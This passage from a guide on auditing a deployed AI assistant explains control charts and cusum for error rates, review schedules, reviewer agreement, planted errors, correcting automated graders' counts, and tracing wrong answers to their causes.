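where p is now the true error rate and C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k transcripts from 400. If the true rate is still 3%, q is 0.26%, so the operator gets a false alarm about once in seven years. If the rate has risen to 6%, q is 61%. The average wait for an alarm is 1/q, or 1.6 weeks. With 100 transcripts a week, the limit rises to 8.1% and it takes 9 errors to raise an alarm:

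| Transcripts a week | Errors that raise an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a rise to 4.5% | Average time to notice a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 23 | 383 weeks | 7.2 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| 100 | 9 | 311 weeks | 27 weeks | 6.8 weeks |

These are averages, and some operators will wait longer. The chance that a rise to 6% is still unnoticed after four weeks is 2% with 400 transcripts a week and 53% with 100. If the rise produces 300 extra wrong conversations a week, about 490 accumulate during the average delay with the larger sample and 2,050 with the smaller one. The larger sample takes 30 more reviewer hours a week.

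If the total amount of reading stays the same, reading more often does not always detect a change much sooner. An operator that reads 400 transcripts once a month notices a rise in the error rate to 6% after about 7.1 weeks on average, hardly later than one that reads 100 a week. Weekly reading has a much bigger advantage when the fault is severe. If the error rate jumps to 20%, either sample will almost certainly reveal it at the first review, which comes after about 1,700 extra wrong conversations for the weekly reader and about 7,400 for the monthly reader.

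The chart also depends on a good estimate of the normal rate. Twelve errors in a sample of 400 (3%) could easily come from an assistant with a true rate of 4%. If the operator set its limit from that sample, it would get a false alarm every 18 weeks on average instead of every 383. Ten weeks of reviews would give the normal rate to within about half a percentage point, provided the assistant did not change during that time.

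The chart tracks the errors that reviewers mark, so a stricter reviewer or a new definition of a material error can also push it over the upper limit, even if the assistant hasn't changed. The chart has a lower limit too, at about 0.4%. A week with one error or none falls below it, which could mean that the assistant has improved or that reviewers have started to skim.

### Adding up small excesses

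A control chart judges each week separately. If the operator reads 100 transcripts a week and finds 6, 5, 7 and 6 errors, no week reaches the limit of 9, although four weeks in a row above the usual 3 are suspicious. A cumulative-sum chart, or cusum, adds up these excesses. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954, and Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the usual form:

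Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − K)

Here xₜ is the number of errors in week t, μ is the normal number, and K is half the smallest rise the operator wants to catch quickly. The total starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long run of good weeks doesn't hide a later rise in errors. The operator sets an alarm level H high enough to keep false alarms rare.

Suppose the benefits service wants to catch a rise from 3 errors in 100 to 5. K is then 1, so the service subtracts 4 from each week's errors and adds the result to the running total. If H is 8, the chart might develop like this:

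| Week | Errors in 100 transcripts | Errors minus 4 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | +3 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | +2 | 8 (alarm) |

The method works because chance pushes the errors up in some weeks and down in others, while a lasting fault pushes them up every week. At the normal rate, the running total loses 1 a week on average and keeps returning to zero. At 6%, it gains 2 a week. With the same 100 transcripts a week, the two charts compare as follows:

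| Chart | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a rise to 4.5% | Average time to notice a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, alarm at 9 errors | 311 weeks | 27 weeks | 6.8 weeks |
| Cusum, alarm at a total of 8 | about 470 weeks | 12.6 weeks | 4.6 weeks |

The cusum detects both rises faster and gives fewer false alarms, with no extra reading. It is less useful when a fault is large relative to the weekly variation. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two methods on single measurements. To detect a shift of one sigma, a control chart needs 43.9 measurements on average and a cusum needs 10.4. For a shift of three sigmas, the control chart is slightly faster, at 2.0 against 2.6. Operators can run both charts on the same sample, but will get somewhat more false alarms than with either alone.

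The chapter also describes restarting the running total at half the alarm level after a correction, instead of at zero, so that an unsuccessful fix raises an alarm sooner. In the chapter's one-sigma example, this reduces the average wait for an alarm from 10.4 measurements to 6.35 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

Both charts will eventually raise a false alarm if they run for long enough, whereas the betting method for audits limits the chance of ever raising one. The operator can only choose how often the charts raise false alarms, and SAS, a maker of statistical software, lists economic cost as one basis for that choice. The benefits service would weigh the hours spent investigating a false alarm against 300 wrong conversations for each week of delay in detecting a change.

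### Calendar reviews and reviews after events

The University of Notre Dame publishes this schedule for departments that run their own chatbots:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Weekly in the first month | Read the conversation logs |
| Monthly | Read the logs and note gaps in the content |
| Quarterly | Review the content, and check links and dates |
| After content changes | Run the set of test questions again |
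| Annually | Test everything again and decide whether to keep the chatbot |

The university says chatbots need maintenance because deadlines pass, links break, and the person who understood the system takes another job, but it gives no evidence for its particular review intervals. Di Tunno and Starr also give no evidence for their interval, which is at least every six months for certain regulatory pages. Reading more transcripts in the first month makes sense, because real users soon ask questions that nobody tested. The choice of monthly or quarterly reviews after that appears to rest on judgment.

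How often to review depends on how many conversations a service handles. A fault that raises the error rate by 3 percentage points affects about 1,300 of the benefits assistant's conversations a month, but only six in a departmental chatbot that handles 200. Monthly review may be adequate for the chatbot but far too infrequent for the benefits assistant. An operator can work out its own interval, in weeks, by dividing the number of wrong answers it is prepared to let through by the number a plausible fault would add each week.

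When the operator knows about a change, a review right after it finds faults much faster than reviews on any fixed schedule. In the earlier example, an earnings limit rose and nobody updated the reference text, so 300 conversations a week went wrong, adding 3 percentage points to the overall error rate. An operator that knew the date of the change could pick out ten conversations about that limit on the first day, read them in an hour and find the fault after about 43 wrong answers. Using the control chart with 400 random transcripts a week, it would find the fault after about 490 wrong answers on average.

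The same reasoning applies to a new model or an edited instruction, although these can affect any topic. Re-running a fixed set of test questions, as Notre Dame recommends after content changes, catches some errors before users see them. But the university suggests only 50 to 100 questions, and if a change breaks 3% of answers at random, a set of 50 has a 22% chance of missing them all. Anthropic's word limit passed weeks of testing, so the operator still has to read real transcripts after the change goes live.

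Event-based reviews fail when the operator doesn't know that an event has happened. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure or a new evaluation: a change in the system's capabilities, a drift in its behaviour, or a change to one of its components. An operator that rents a model can record changes to its own components, but often learns of the supplier's changes only by noticing a difference in the model's answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic checks that block a new model version until it meets set standards. These checks work only if the operator can choose when to adopt the new version.

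Operators can monitor a model for unannounced changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent short requests every hour to 189 model services from 10 suppliers for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that the models gave to a single token. Sudden shifts in these probabilities pointed to 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. A change may be an improvement, and some suppliers don't return these probabilities. Where they do, tracking them takes few resources, and a shift is a reason to read a sample that day instead of waiting for the next scheduled review.

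No such signal exists for a new kind of question or an edit that nobody recorded, so the operator also needs a regular random sample. The benefits service could read 100 transcripts a week, plot them on both charts, and add targeted reviews whenever a benefit rule, the model or the script changes. The weekly sample would take 10 reviewer hours. Reviewers would still need about three months on average to notice a rise from 3% to 4.5%, and by then the fault would have spoiled about 1,900 conversations.

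## Judging a transcript: reviewers and automated graders

Every error rate depends on someone's judgment of whether answers were right or wrong. If one reviewer passes answers that another would mark as wrong, or if all reviewers miss the same kind of mistake, reading more transcripts will not correct the error rate.

### From an answer to a verdict

Most answers contain several claims, and a reviewer who judges the whole answer at once can easily miss a wrong claim among right ones. It is safer to list the claims and check each against a named reference, such as a paragraph of the official guidance in force on the day of the conversation.

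Suppose a part-time worker who looks after her mother asks the benefits assistant about the carer's payment. It replies that she must provide at least 35 hours of care a week, that any earnings rule out the payment, and that she can apply online. The reviewer's record might look like this:

| Claim | Reference (invented) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She must provide at least 35 hours of care a week | Carer guidance, paragraph 4 | Correct |
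| Any earnings rule out the payment | Paragraph 7 | Wrong: the rules allow earnings up to a limit |
| She can apply online | Paragraph 15 | Correct |
| Not mentioned: she can backdate her claim by three months | Paragraph 16 | Missing |

The last row comes from the guidance. A reviewer who works only from the answer will probably never add it, because nothing in the answer prompts the check.

The reviewer then grades the conversation by its worst error:

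| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every claim matches the reference and nothing important is missing | |
| 1 | Minor: the error would not change what the person does | Uses the old name of a form |
| 2 | Material: the error could cost the person money, time or a valid claim | Says any earnings rule out the payment |
| 3 | Severe: the error could cause serious or lasting harm | Tells a tenant to ignore an eviction notice |
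| Unresolved | The reference does not settle the question | Refer to a benefits specialist |

Grades 2 and 3 count towards the error rate. The carer's conversation gets a 2 and counts once, although it contains two material errors.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a similar scheme for notes that an AI system drafts by listening to medical appointments. Physicians checked 356 of 7,545 notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, fabrications and bias. They graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Grading potential harm makes sense because reviewers seldom know what happened to the person afterwards.

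The record should also include the sentence from the reference that decided the verdict, so that a colleague can check it after the guidance has changed. Badly designed forms can corrupt these records. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) audited the review records of a private project on Japanese care notes. The form did not collect severity ratings for added errors, and the software stored them all as "high". The scoring program also returned a perfect score of 1.0 when there was nothing to score.

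### Agreement between reviewers

An operator can test whether its rubric is clear by having two reviewers judge the same transcripts separately. Suppose they read 200:

| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: wrong | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| First reviewer: correct | 6 | 180 | 186 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

They agree on 188 transcripts, or 94%. But most answers are correct, so two people who marked 7% of transcripts at random would also agree most of the time. They would both say "wrong" in 0.07 × 0.07 of cases and both say "correct" in 0.93 × 0.93, which adds up to 87%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers improve on that:

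κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each reviewer had marked half the transcripts as wrong and they had still agreed on 94%, kappa would have been 0.88. Kappa is therefore hard to compare between services with different error rates, so it helps to look at the errors directly. Of the 20 transcripts that at least one reviewer marked as wrong, both marked only 8.

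For severity grades, a weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the common quadratic version, a disagreement between grades 0 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between 0 and 1.

The operator can use the 12 disputed transcripts to find what to fix. If one reviewer treats a missing backdating rule as material and the other as minor, the rubric needs an example. For a study of medical students' notes at Yale, eight reviewers scored three sample notes independently, then compared their scores in a 75-minute meeting. They agreed on how to judge physical findings and dropped two of the twelve headings because the students' teaching materials did not explicitly cover them. Their target was 0.80 on the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical scores.

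Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. For example, two reviewers who both learned last year's earnings limit will both pass an answer that wrongly uses it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that omissions are particularly hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that is not there. But it also reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. A garbled word from speech recognition often looks wrong, though, whereas a language model can make a mistake in a sentence that reads well.

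Polished text may discourage people from checking it. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a trial covering 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. This is consistent with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes, although the AI-written summaries may also have needed fewer edits for style.

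A good track record can make this worse. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters with the help of boxes drawn by a mock AI model. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. Similarly, as an assistant improves, it would make fewer errors, but its reviewers could miss a larger share of them.

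People searching for a target miss it far more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among radiologists and American airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn. The size of the effect may differ when people check benefit rules instead of searching X-rays, but a reviewer who has passed 30 correct answers in a row has a similar reason to expect the next one to be correct.

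### AI note-takers in Ontario and at Yale

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose AI systems that write doctors' notes from recorded conversations. The procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what the speakers had said. All 20 systems that Supply Ontario went on to approve had made mistakes:

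| Problem | Systems, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information or suggested treatment that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed some or all of the mental health details in both tests | 6 |

One of the fabricated statements was "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any one system makes mistakes, and the notes came from procurement tests, so no patient was affected. The results are better evidence of which kinds of error to look for. Omissions affected the most systems and are the hardest errors for reviewers to see.

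The errors the evaluators found hardly affected the decision. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 30%. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still pass. Vendors also produced their notes offline and only had to sign a statement that they had not edited them. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight.

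According to an article on Mondaq, the responsible minister replied that the errors had come up in testing and that doctors oversee everything the systems produce. Officials added that nobody had reported harm to patients from the systems, which about 5,000 physicians were using. OntarioMD, a digital health organisation that had supplied some of the evaluators, had given doctors guidelines on checking the notes, but the systems did not make doctors confirm that they had checked them. Even if a doctor clicked a button to confirm, that would not prove they had checked the note. *From authoring to editing* argues that published studies of these systems in use measure time and workload and do not establish whether clinicians catch the errors.

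In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people revise their own notes with an AI version beside them. At Yale, all 104 first-year medical students examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note. Forty-seven of them volunteered to read an AI note of the same encounter and submit a revised version of their own. Reviewers then scored the original and revised notes under ten headings without knowing which was which.

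The only notable change was in the "chief complaint", the patient's main reason for coming. Its average score fell from 69.1 to 59.6 out of 100, and the number of unacceptable entries rose from 3 to 7. This was probably because the scoring scheme required the duration of the symptoms, which only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave in that section. Some students apparently copied the shorter version, although 26 of the 47 agreed that the AI note had left out important details.

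This is weak evidence of harm. The P value was .05, and if the AI notes had no effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result that strong about 40% of the time. The scoring also emphasised the structure of the notes, so the study does not show how many false statements the students would have caught.

Talwalkar and colleagues suggest that the students' notes held up because the students had to write their own first. In practice, doctors usually start from the AI draft. But forming a judgment first may not be enough. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring physicians to make an independent assessment did not improve their oversight of a diagnostic AI system.

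### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

An operator cannot count the errors its reviewers miss in ordinary traffic, because nobody knows they are there. It can measure sensitivity by adding transcripts with known errors to the queue:

1. It takes real transcripts that two experts have confirmed as correct.
2. It changes one thing in each, such as an amount, a condition or a missing exception.
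3. An expert confirms that the altered answer is now materially wrong.
4. The altered transcripts go into the normal queue, where reviewers cannot tell them from the rest.
5. The operator counts how many the reviewers mark, and leaves them out when it calculates the assistant's error rate.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) provides some examples to follow for the second step, taken from tests on scientific papers. The errors planted in those papers include a number that contradicts the paper's own results, a claim stronger than the evidence supports, and a reversed conclusion.

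If reviewers catch 32 of 40 planted errors, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of 65% to 90%. Collecting 40 natural errors would take about 800 transcripts at a true error rate of 5%, and somebody would have to find any errors the reviewers missed.

The sensitivity measured with planted errors depends on how hard those errors are to see. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used planted errors to test automated reviewers of scientific papers. On astrophysics papers, detection ranged from under 3% to about 71% depending on the system, and nearly every system did better as the errors became more obvious. The measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the benefits reviewers catch 90% of wrong amounts and 40% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each would give a sensitivity of 65%, but if four in five real errors are omissions, the reviewers would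 catch only 50% of real errors. The operator should therefore base its planted errors on those it has confirmed in real traffic.

Planted errors can also distort the test by making errors more common. If one transcript in five contains a planted error, reviewers soon expect to find errors and may read more carefully than usual. Planting a few errors a week over several months gives a more realistic figure.

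Some planted errors may not be errors. In the care-notes project, reviewers rejected 9 of 31 planted errors, which may mean that the plants were flawed or that the reviewers were wrong. They also added 79 errors that nobody had planted. The project recorded the planted errors as an automated grader's findings, so a standard scoring program would have reported a precision of 0.710 (22 / 31) and a sensitivity of 0.218 (22 / 101). Chang and Zhu point out that neither figure measures a grader's performance, because the records contained no grader output. They recommend keeping separate records of what the operator planted, what the grader marked, what people confirmed or rejected, and what people added.

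### What an automated grader sees

An automated grader is usually a language model that receives a transcript and a rubric and returns a grade. It can read all 10,000 weekly conversations, but without the current guidance it has to compare each answer with what it learned in training, which may include last year's earnings limit. If it receives only the passages the assistant's search returned, it will pass an answer that repeats an outdated page, just as a self-check would.

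Automated auditors can find more faults when they have more context. Mohl and colleagues cite a test in which adding full transcripts raised the share of known faults that an auditor found from 83.3% to 91.7%. The gain was inconsistent on a second set of tests, where only summaries were available.

Automated graders, like people, miss some kinds of error more than others. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model that reviewed work in a fresh session caught 48% of factual errors, 19% of omissions and 13% of contextual errors. Its rates when reviewing in the original session were within 6 percentage points of these for every type of error, so a fresh session did little to help it find omissions.

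Factors unrelated to accuracy also affect graders' scores. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, cite research showing that an answer's score can change with its position in a comparison or the wording of the grader's instructions. They add that a grader may score long answers higher whether or not they are correct, and that its scores can drift over time.

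A further bias is self-preference, where a model favours its own output. It may extend to models from the same family, and Chang and Zhu list relationships between models among the influences on automated graders. This can mislead an operator that is choosing a new model. Suppose a grader catches 60% of the errors made by a model from its own family and 80% of those made by a competitor's, and wrongly marks 5% of correct answers from either:

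| Model under test | True error rate | Grader's sensitivity | Marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the grader | 4% | 0.6 | 7.2% |
| Competitor | 3% | 0.8 | 7.25% |

The two models look equally good, although the competitor makes a quarter fewer errors. Grading more conversations would only make the operator more confident in this false result. Ao and colleagues prove that when biases can differ in this way, no number of automated scores can guarantee finding the better system. A grader from a third company may reduce the problem, but the operator still needs human verdicts on both models to check.

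### How scanners compared with people

Mohl and colleagues tested graders of this kind, which they call scanners, on records of AI models taking standard tests. The scanners used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for four flaws in the tests: access to the correct answer, broken tools, unclear requirements for the answer's format, and tasks that a model could pass by guessing. People then judged 742 test transcripts on a severity scale from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as a flaw. The total adds up the samples for the four flaws, so a transcript that people checked for two of them would count twice. After weighting for how they had chosen the transcripts, the researchers got these results:

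| Flaw | Judged by people | GPT-5.4 sensitivity | GPT-5.4 specificity | Sonnet 4.6 sensitivity | Sonnet 4.6 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 333 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Guessable task | 79 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Broken tools | 167 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.92 |

Neither model was better on every flaw. GPT-5.4 caught nearly all the guessable tasks but only a quarter of the unclear formats. When a flaw was rare, most reports of it were false alarms even at a specificity of 0.89, and only 16% of GPT-5.4's reports of broken tools were right. Counting a flaw when either scanner reported it generally caught more flaws but also raised more false alarms.

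A scanner can also agree well with people overall but miss most of the flaws. For unclear formats, GPT-5.4 had a weighted kappa of 0.74, one of the highest in the study, but a sensitivity of only 0.25. An operator should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity as well as agreement.

Performance also varied with the test, often because a scanner lacked information about the test's purpose. In a test that requires models to find security holes, the scanners reported almost every transcript as giving improper access to information. In another, where setting up the software is part of the task, GPT-5.4 often reported setup difficulties as broken tools. It also wrongly classified the exchange of messages in ordinary customer-service conversations as a leak of information. The researchers had not included such conversations when developing the scanners. A benefits service that buys a ready-made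 grader could have the same problem.

The human verdicts are an imperfect standard. Reviewers of these test transcripts could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their verdicts towards it, and the researchers say that people may also have missed flaws. Some estimates also rest on very few cases. People confirmed broken tools in only ten transcripts, so GPT-5.4's sensitivity of 0.74 has a 95% interval of 0.42 to 1. The scanners still found verified flaws in widely used tests, including some that people reviewing a random sample would probably have missed.

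### Correcting the grader's count

If an operator knows how often its grader makes mistakes, it can correct the marked rate. Rearranging the relation between the marked rate and the true error rate gives

error rate = (marked rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader marks 8% of the benefits assistant's conversations as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.65, or 4.6%. Of the 800 conversations it marks in a week, about 323 are truly wrong and 477 are correct. It misses about 138 other wrong conversations.

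The estimate is very sensitive to specificity:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.6 | Sensitivity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 5.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.97 | 8.8% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

If the operator tests the grader on 400 transcripts known to be correct and it marks 20 of them as incorrect, the estimated specificity is 95%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. That uncertainty alone covers nearly the whole range from the table's top row to its bottom row.

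Specificity can also change when the traffic does. GPT-5.4's specificity for broken tools was 0.74 on the transcripts that Mohl and colleagues used for development and 0.89 on the later test transcripts. With the earlier figure, the formula gives a negative error rate whenever the scanner marks fewer than 26% of transcripts. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but an estimate that is off by 3 points is hard to notice.

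It is therefore safer to have people judge a sample of the same week's traffic. Ao and colleagues start from the grader's average over all N conversations and add a correction from those that people reviewed:

estimate = average of F + (1/N) × sum of (Y − F) / π

Here F is the grader's score (1 for wrong, 0 for correct), Y is the reviewer's verdict on the same scale, and π is the chance that the transcript was selected for review. Dividing by π is the Horvitz–Thompson weighting already used for flagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the conversations that the grader marked as wrong and 200 of those it marked as correct:

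| Grader's mark | Conversations | Read | Truly wrong | Each stands for | Correction to the grader's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 800 | 200 | 80 | 4 | −120 × 4 = −480 |
| Correct | 9,200 | 200 | 3 | 46 | +3 × 46 = +138 |

The corrected count is 800 − 480 + 138 = 458 conversations, or 4.6% again, but the operator did not need to know the grader's sensitivity or specificity beforehand. For yes-or-no marks in two groups, the method gives the same answer as weighting the reviewers' verdicts directly. The general form also works for graders that score on a scale and for review rates that vary between transcripts.

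If people read only the transcripts the grader marks, the estimate in this example falls to 320 errors, or 3.2%. The share of errors among all 400 reviewed transcripts, 21%, is no better an estimate. Ao and colleagues prove that such an average can stay wrong no matter how many transcripts people review, if the grader's scores influence which ones they read.

With only 3 errors in 200, the 95% interval for the number of wrong conversations among those marked correct runs from about 50 to 400. The correction also accounts only for the grader's disagreements with the reviewers, not for the reviewers' own mistakes. If the reviewers miss one error in five and raise no false alarms, the true error rate is about 5.7%. Reviewers should give their verdicts before they see the grader's, so that its mistakes do not influence them.

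### A minimum of human review in every segment

A correction calculated for the whole service can be badly wrong for one part of it. Suppose the assistant gets 15% of its 300 weekly Welsh conversations wrong, and the grader, which is weak in Welsh, catches only a fifth of those errors. With the usual specificity of 0.95, the grader marks about 7.3% of the Welsh conversations as wrong (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.05). It marks 8% overall, so Welsh looks slightly better than average. Correcting the Welsh figure with the sensitivity measured on the whole service gives an estimated error rate of 3.5%, less than a quarter of the true 15%.

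Only human verdicts on Welsh conversations can reveal this. If reviewers never read any, π is zero for that segment and weighting cannot help. Ao and colleagues therefore concentrate human review where it is most informative but keep a routine rate above zero everywhere. That rate can still be too low. Reading one Welsh conversation a month would keep π above zero but leave the problem hidden for most of a year.

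Suppose a Welsh-speaking reviewer spends an hour a week reading ten random conversations and catches 80% of the errors. The reviewer has a 72% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and a better than 99% chance within four weeks. By then the reviewer would have marked about five of the 40 conversations as wrong, enough to show that the grader's figure for Welsh is far too low.

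## From a wrong answer to a tested correction

When a reviewer marks an answer as wrong, the operator does not yet know what to change. An instruction to answer in one sentence led the benefits assistant to tell a carer that any earnings rule out the payment. Several other faults could have produced the same reply, and fixing one of those instead would have left the mistake in place.

### One mistake, several causes

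Suppose reviewers find that reply in six transcripts:

| What the transcript shows | Cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing on carers' earnings, because no page covers them | Missing reference text | Write the text |
| The search returned an old page that gives a stricter rule | Outdated reference text | Correct or remove the page |
| Paragraph 7 of the guidance gives the earnings limit, but the search returned only paragraphs 4 and 15 | Text present but not retrieved | Fix the search |
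| The search returned paragraph 7, but an instruction limited the answer to one sentence | Bad instruction | Change the instruction |
| The search returned paragraph 7, no instruction interfered, and the model contradicted the text | Model fault | Add a check in code, or hand the topic to a person |
| The assistant called an earnings calculator, which timed out, and the model answered without the result | Failed tool | Repair the tool, and block answers when it fails |

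The user sees the same sentence each time, but depending on the cause, the repair may fall to a writer, a search engineer or whoever maintains the calculator. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system built to address this problem for an assistant that helps people use the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The system assigns each failure to one of five causes: missing knowledge, retrieval, instructions, the model or a tool.

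Sometimes the assistant is not at fault. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system at the delivery company Meituan that also looks for faulty verdicts and for infrastructure failures, such as a missing record. If a reviewer checked the carer's answer against last year's limit, the operator needs to correct the verdict and leave the assistant unchanged.

A long conversation can contain several faults, and the earliest usually matters most. If a tool returned the wrong earnings figure, a later mistake by the model may only be a result of that error. The Meituan team therefore traces each failure back to the first wrong step and repairs the component that caused it.

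### Was the text sufficient, and did the answer exist?

Two questions separate missing text from text that the search failed to return:

1. Did the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the user?
2. If not, did the answer exist anywhere in the collection?

If the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question, the operator should look at the instructions and the model. If the answer was elsewhere in the collection, the search failed. If it was nowhere in the collection, somebody has to write it.

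The first question comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which defines a set of passages as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient. Likewise, a passage warning that "earnings may affect your claim" is relevant to the carer's question but does not answer it.

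Applying this test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a model can apply it to large numbers of transcripts. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. But under the definition, a passage counts as sufficient even if the answer it gives is wrong, so an outdated page can pass. The Argonne system has a similar weakness because it checks an answer's claims against the assistant's own document collection.

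Answering the second question requires a wider search than the one the assistant ran. The Argonne system rewrites the user's question in several ways and searches by both meaning and keyword. For a complicated question, it lists the facts that an answer needs, marks the essential ones and looks for each. The component that judges the passages is never given the assistant's answer, because a bad answer could make good passages look inadequate.

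Checking whether a missing fact is already in the collection can save a lot of writing. When the Argonne team compared the retrieved passages with reference answers, 76% of the facts missing from the passages were already in the collection. An operator that wrote a new page for each missing fact would mostly duplicate existing text, and the search might well miss the new page too.

A right answer does not prove that the search found sufficient passages. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 sometimes answered wrongly when the passages were sufficient, and answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when they were not. Adding passages also made the models less likely to decline a question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. The figures will differ for current models, but the pattern suggests why a gap in the guidance can lead to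 a confident wrong answer instead of "I don't know".

### Confirming the cause

A transcript suggests a cause but seldom proves it. A survey of diagnostic methods, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), points out that finding where a failure began does not establish whether a proposed change would resolve it. The operator can test its suspicion by running the same question again with one thing changed. Suppose it runs the carer's question 20 times in each of three versions, always with the same retrieved passages:

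| Version | Wrong answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17 |
| Different model, same instructions | 15 |
| Same model, one-sentence instruction removed | 2 |

This is strong evidence that the instruction was at fault. If the operator had rerun the search each time, different passages could have explained the improvement.

The Meituan team uses this kind of controlled replay where it can, varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. It doesn't blame an instruction just because somebody changed it shortly before the failure. When replay can't isolate a cause, the team records several causes or "unknown". Recording "unknown" is more useful than guessing, because a guess could lead someone to repair a part that may be working.

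### Choosing a repair

Editing a reference text is usually the narrowest repair because it affects only answers that draw on that text, whereas an instruction can affect every conversation. If the model misreads paragraph 7 because the limit appears in a footnote, moving the limit into the main sentence is safer than adding an instruction about carers' earnings, and it does not lengthen the script. If the search misses paragraph 7, the operator can add words claimants use, such as "part-time job", or change how the guidance is split so that a rule and its exception stay in one passage.

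A check in code suits facts that a program can verify. For example, a program could compare any earnings limit in a draft answer with a table of current limits and block the draft if they differ. The program makes this comparison every time, whereas a model may not follow an instruction to check the limit. But the program would miss the false claim "any earnings rule out the payment", because it contains no figure to compare.

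Some questions should go to a person, either because the answer depends on judgment or because the operator has not found the cause of a dangerous error. The operator can also withdraw a topic so that the assistant stops answering questions about it. This is often the right first step during an investigation, but the operator has to define the topic by meaning rather than exact wording.

In January 2026, Google withdrew its AI summaries for some searches about liver tests after a *Guardian* investigation found that they gave normal ranges without accounting for factors such as age and sex. According to Storyboard18, the summaries disappeared for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" but at first still appeared for variations such as "lft reference range". Several hours after the *Guardian* published its report, none of the variations tested produced a summary. Android Authority's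 *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that Google had removed the summaries only for specific phrases, not for all health searches.

### Why correcting the model in conversation does not last

If a member of staff tells the assistant that carers can earn up to a limit, it will probably apologise and correct its answer. The next carer may still get the wrong answer, because the correction is only text in the history of that conversation. It does not change the model's internal numbers, which are set in training.

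Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its standard interface as stateless, so the operator's software sends the model the whole conversation with each new user message. OpenAI likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless" unless the software supplies earlier messages. Both companies can store a conversation so the software needn't resend it, but this does not pass a correction on to other users. OpenAI says it does not train its models on data sent through its interface without the customer's explicit consent, so the operator cannot expect a later model to have learned from the exchange.

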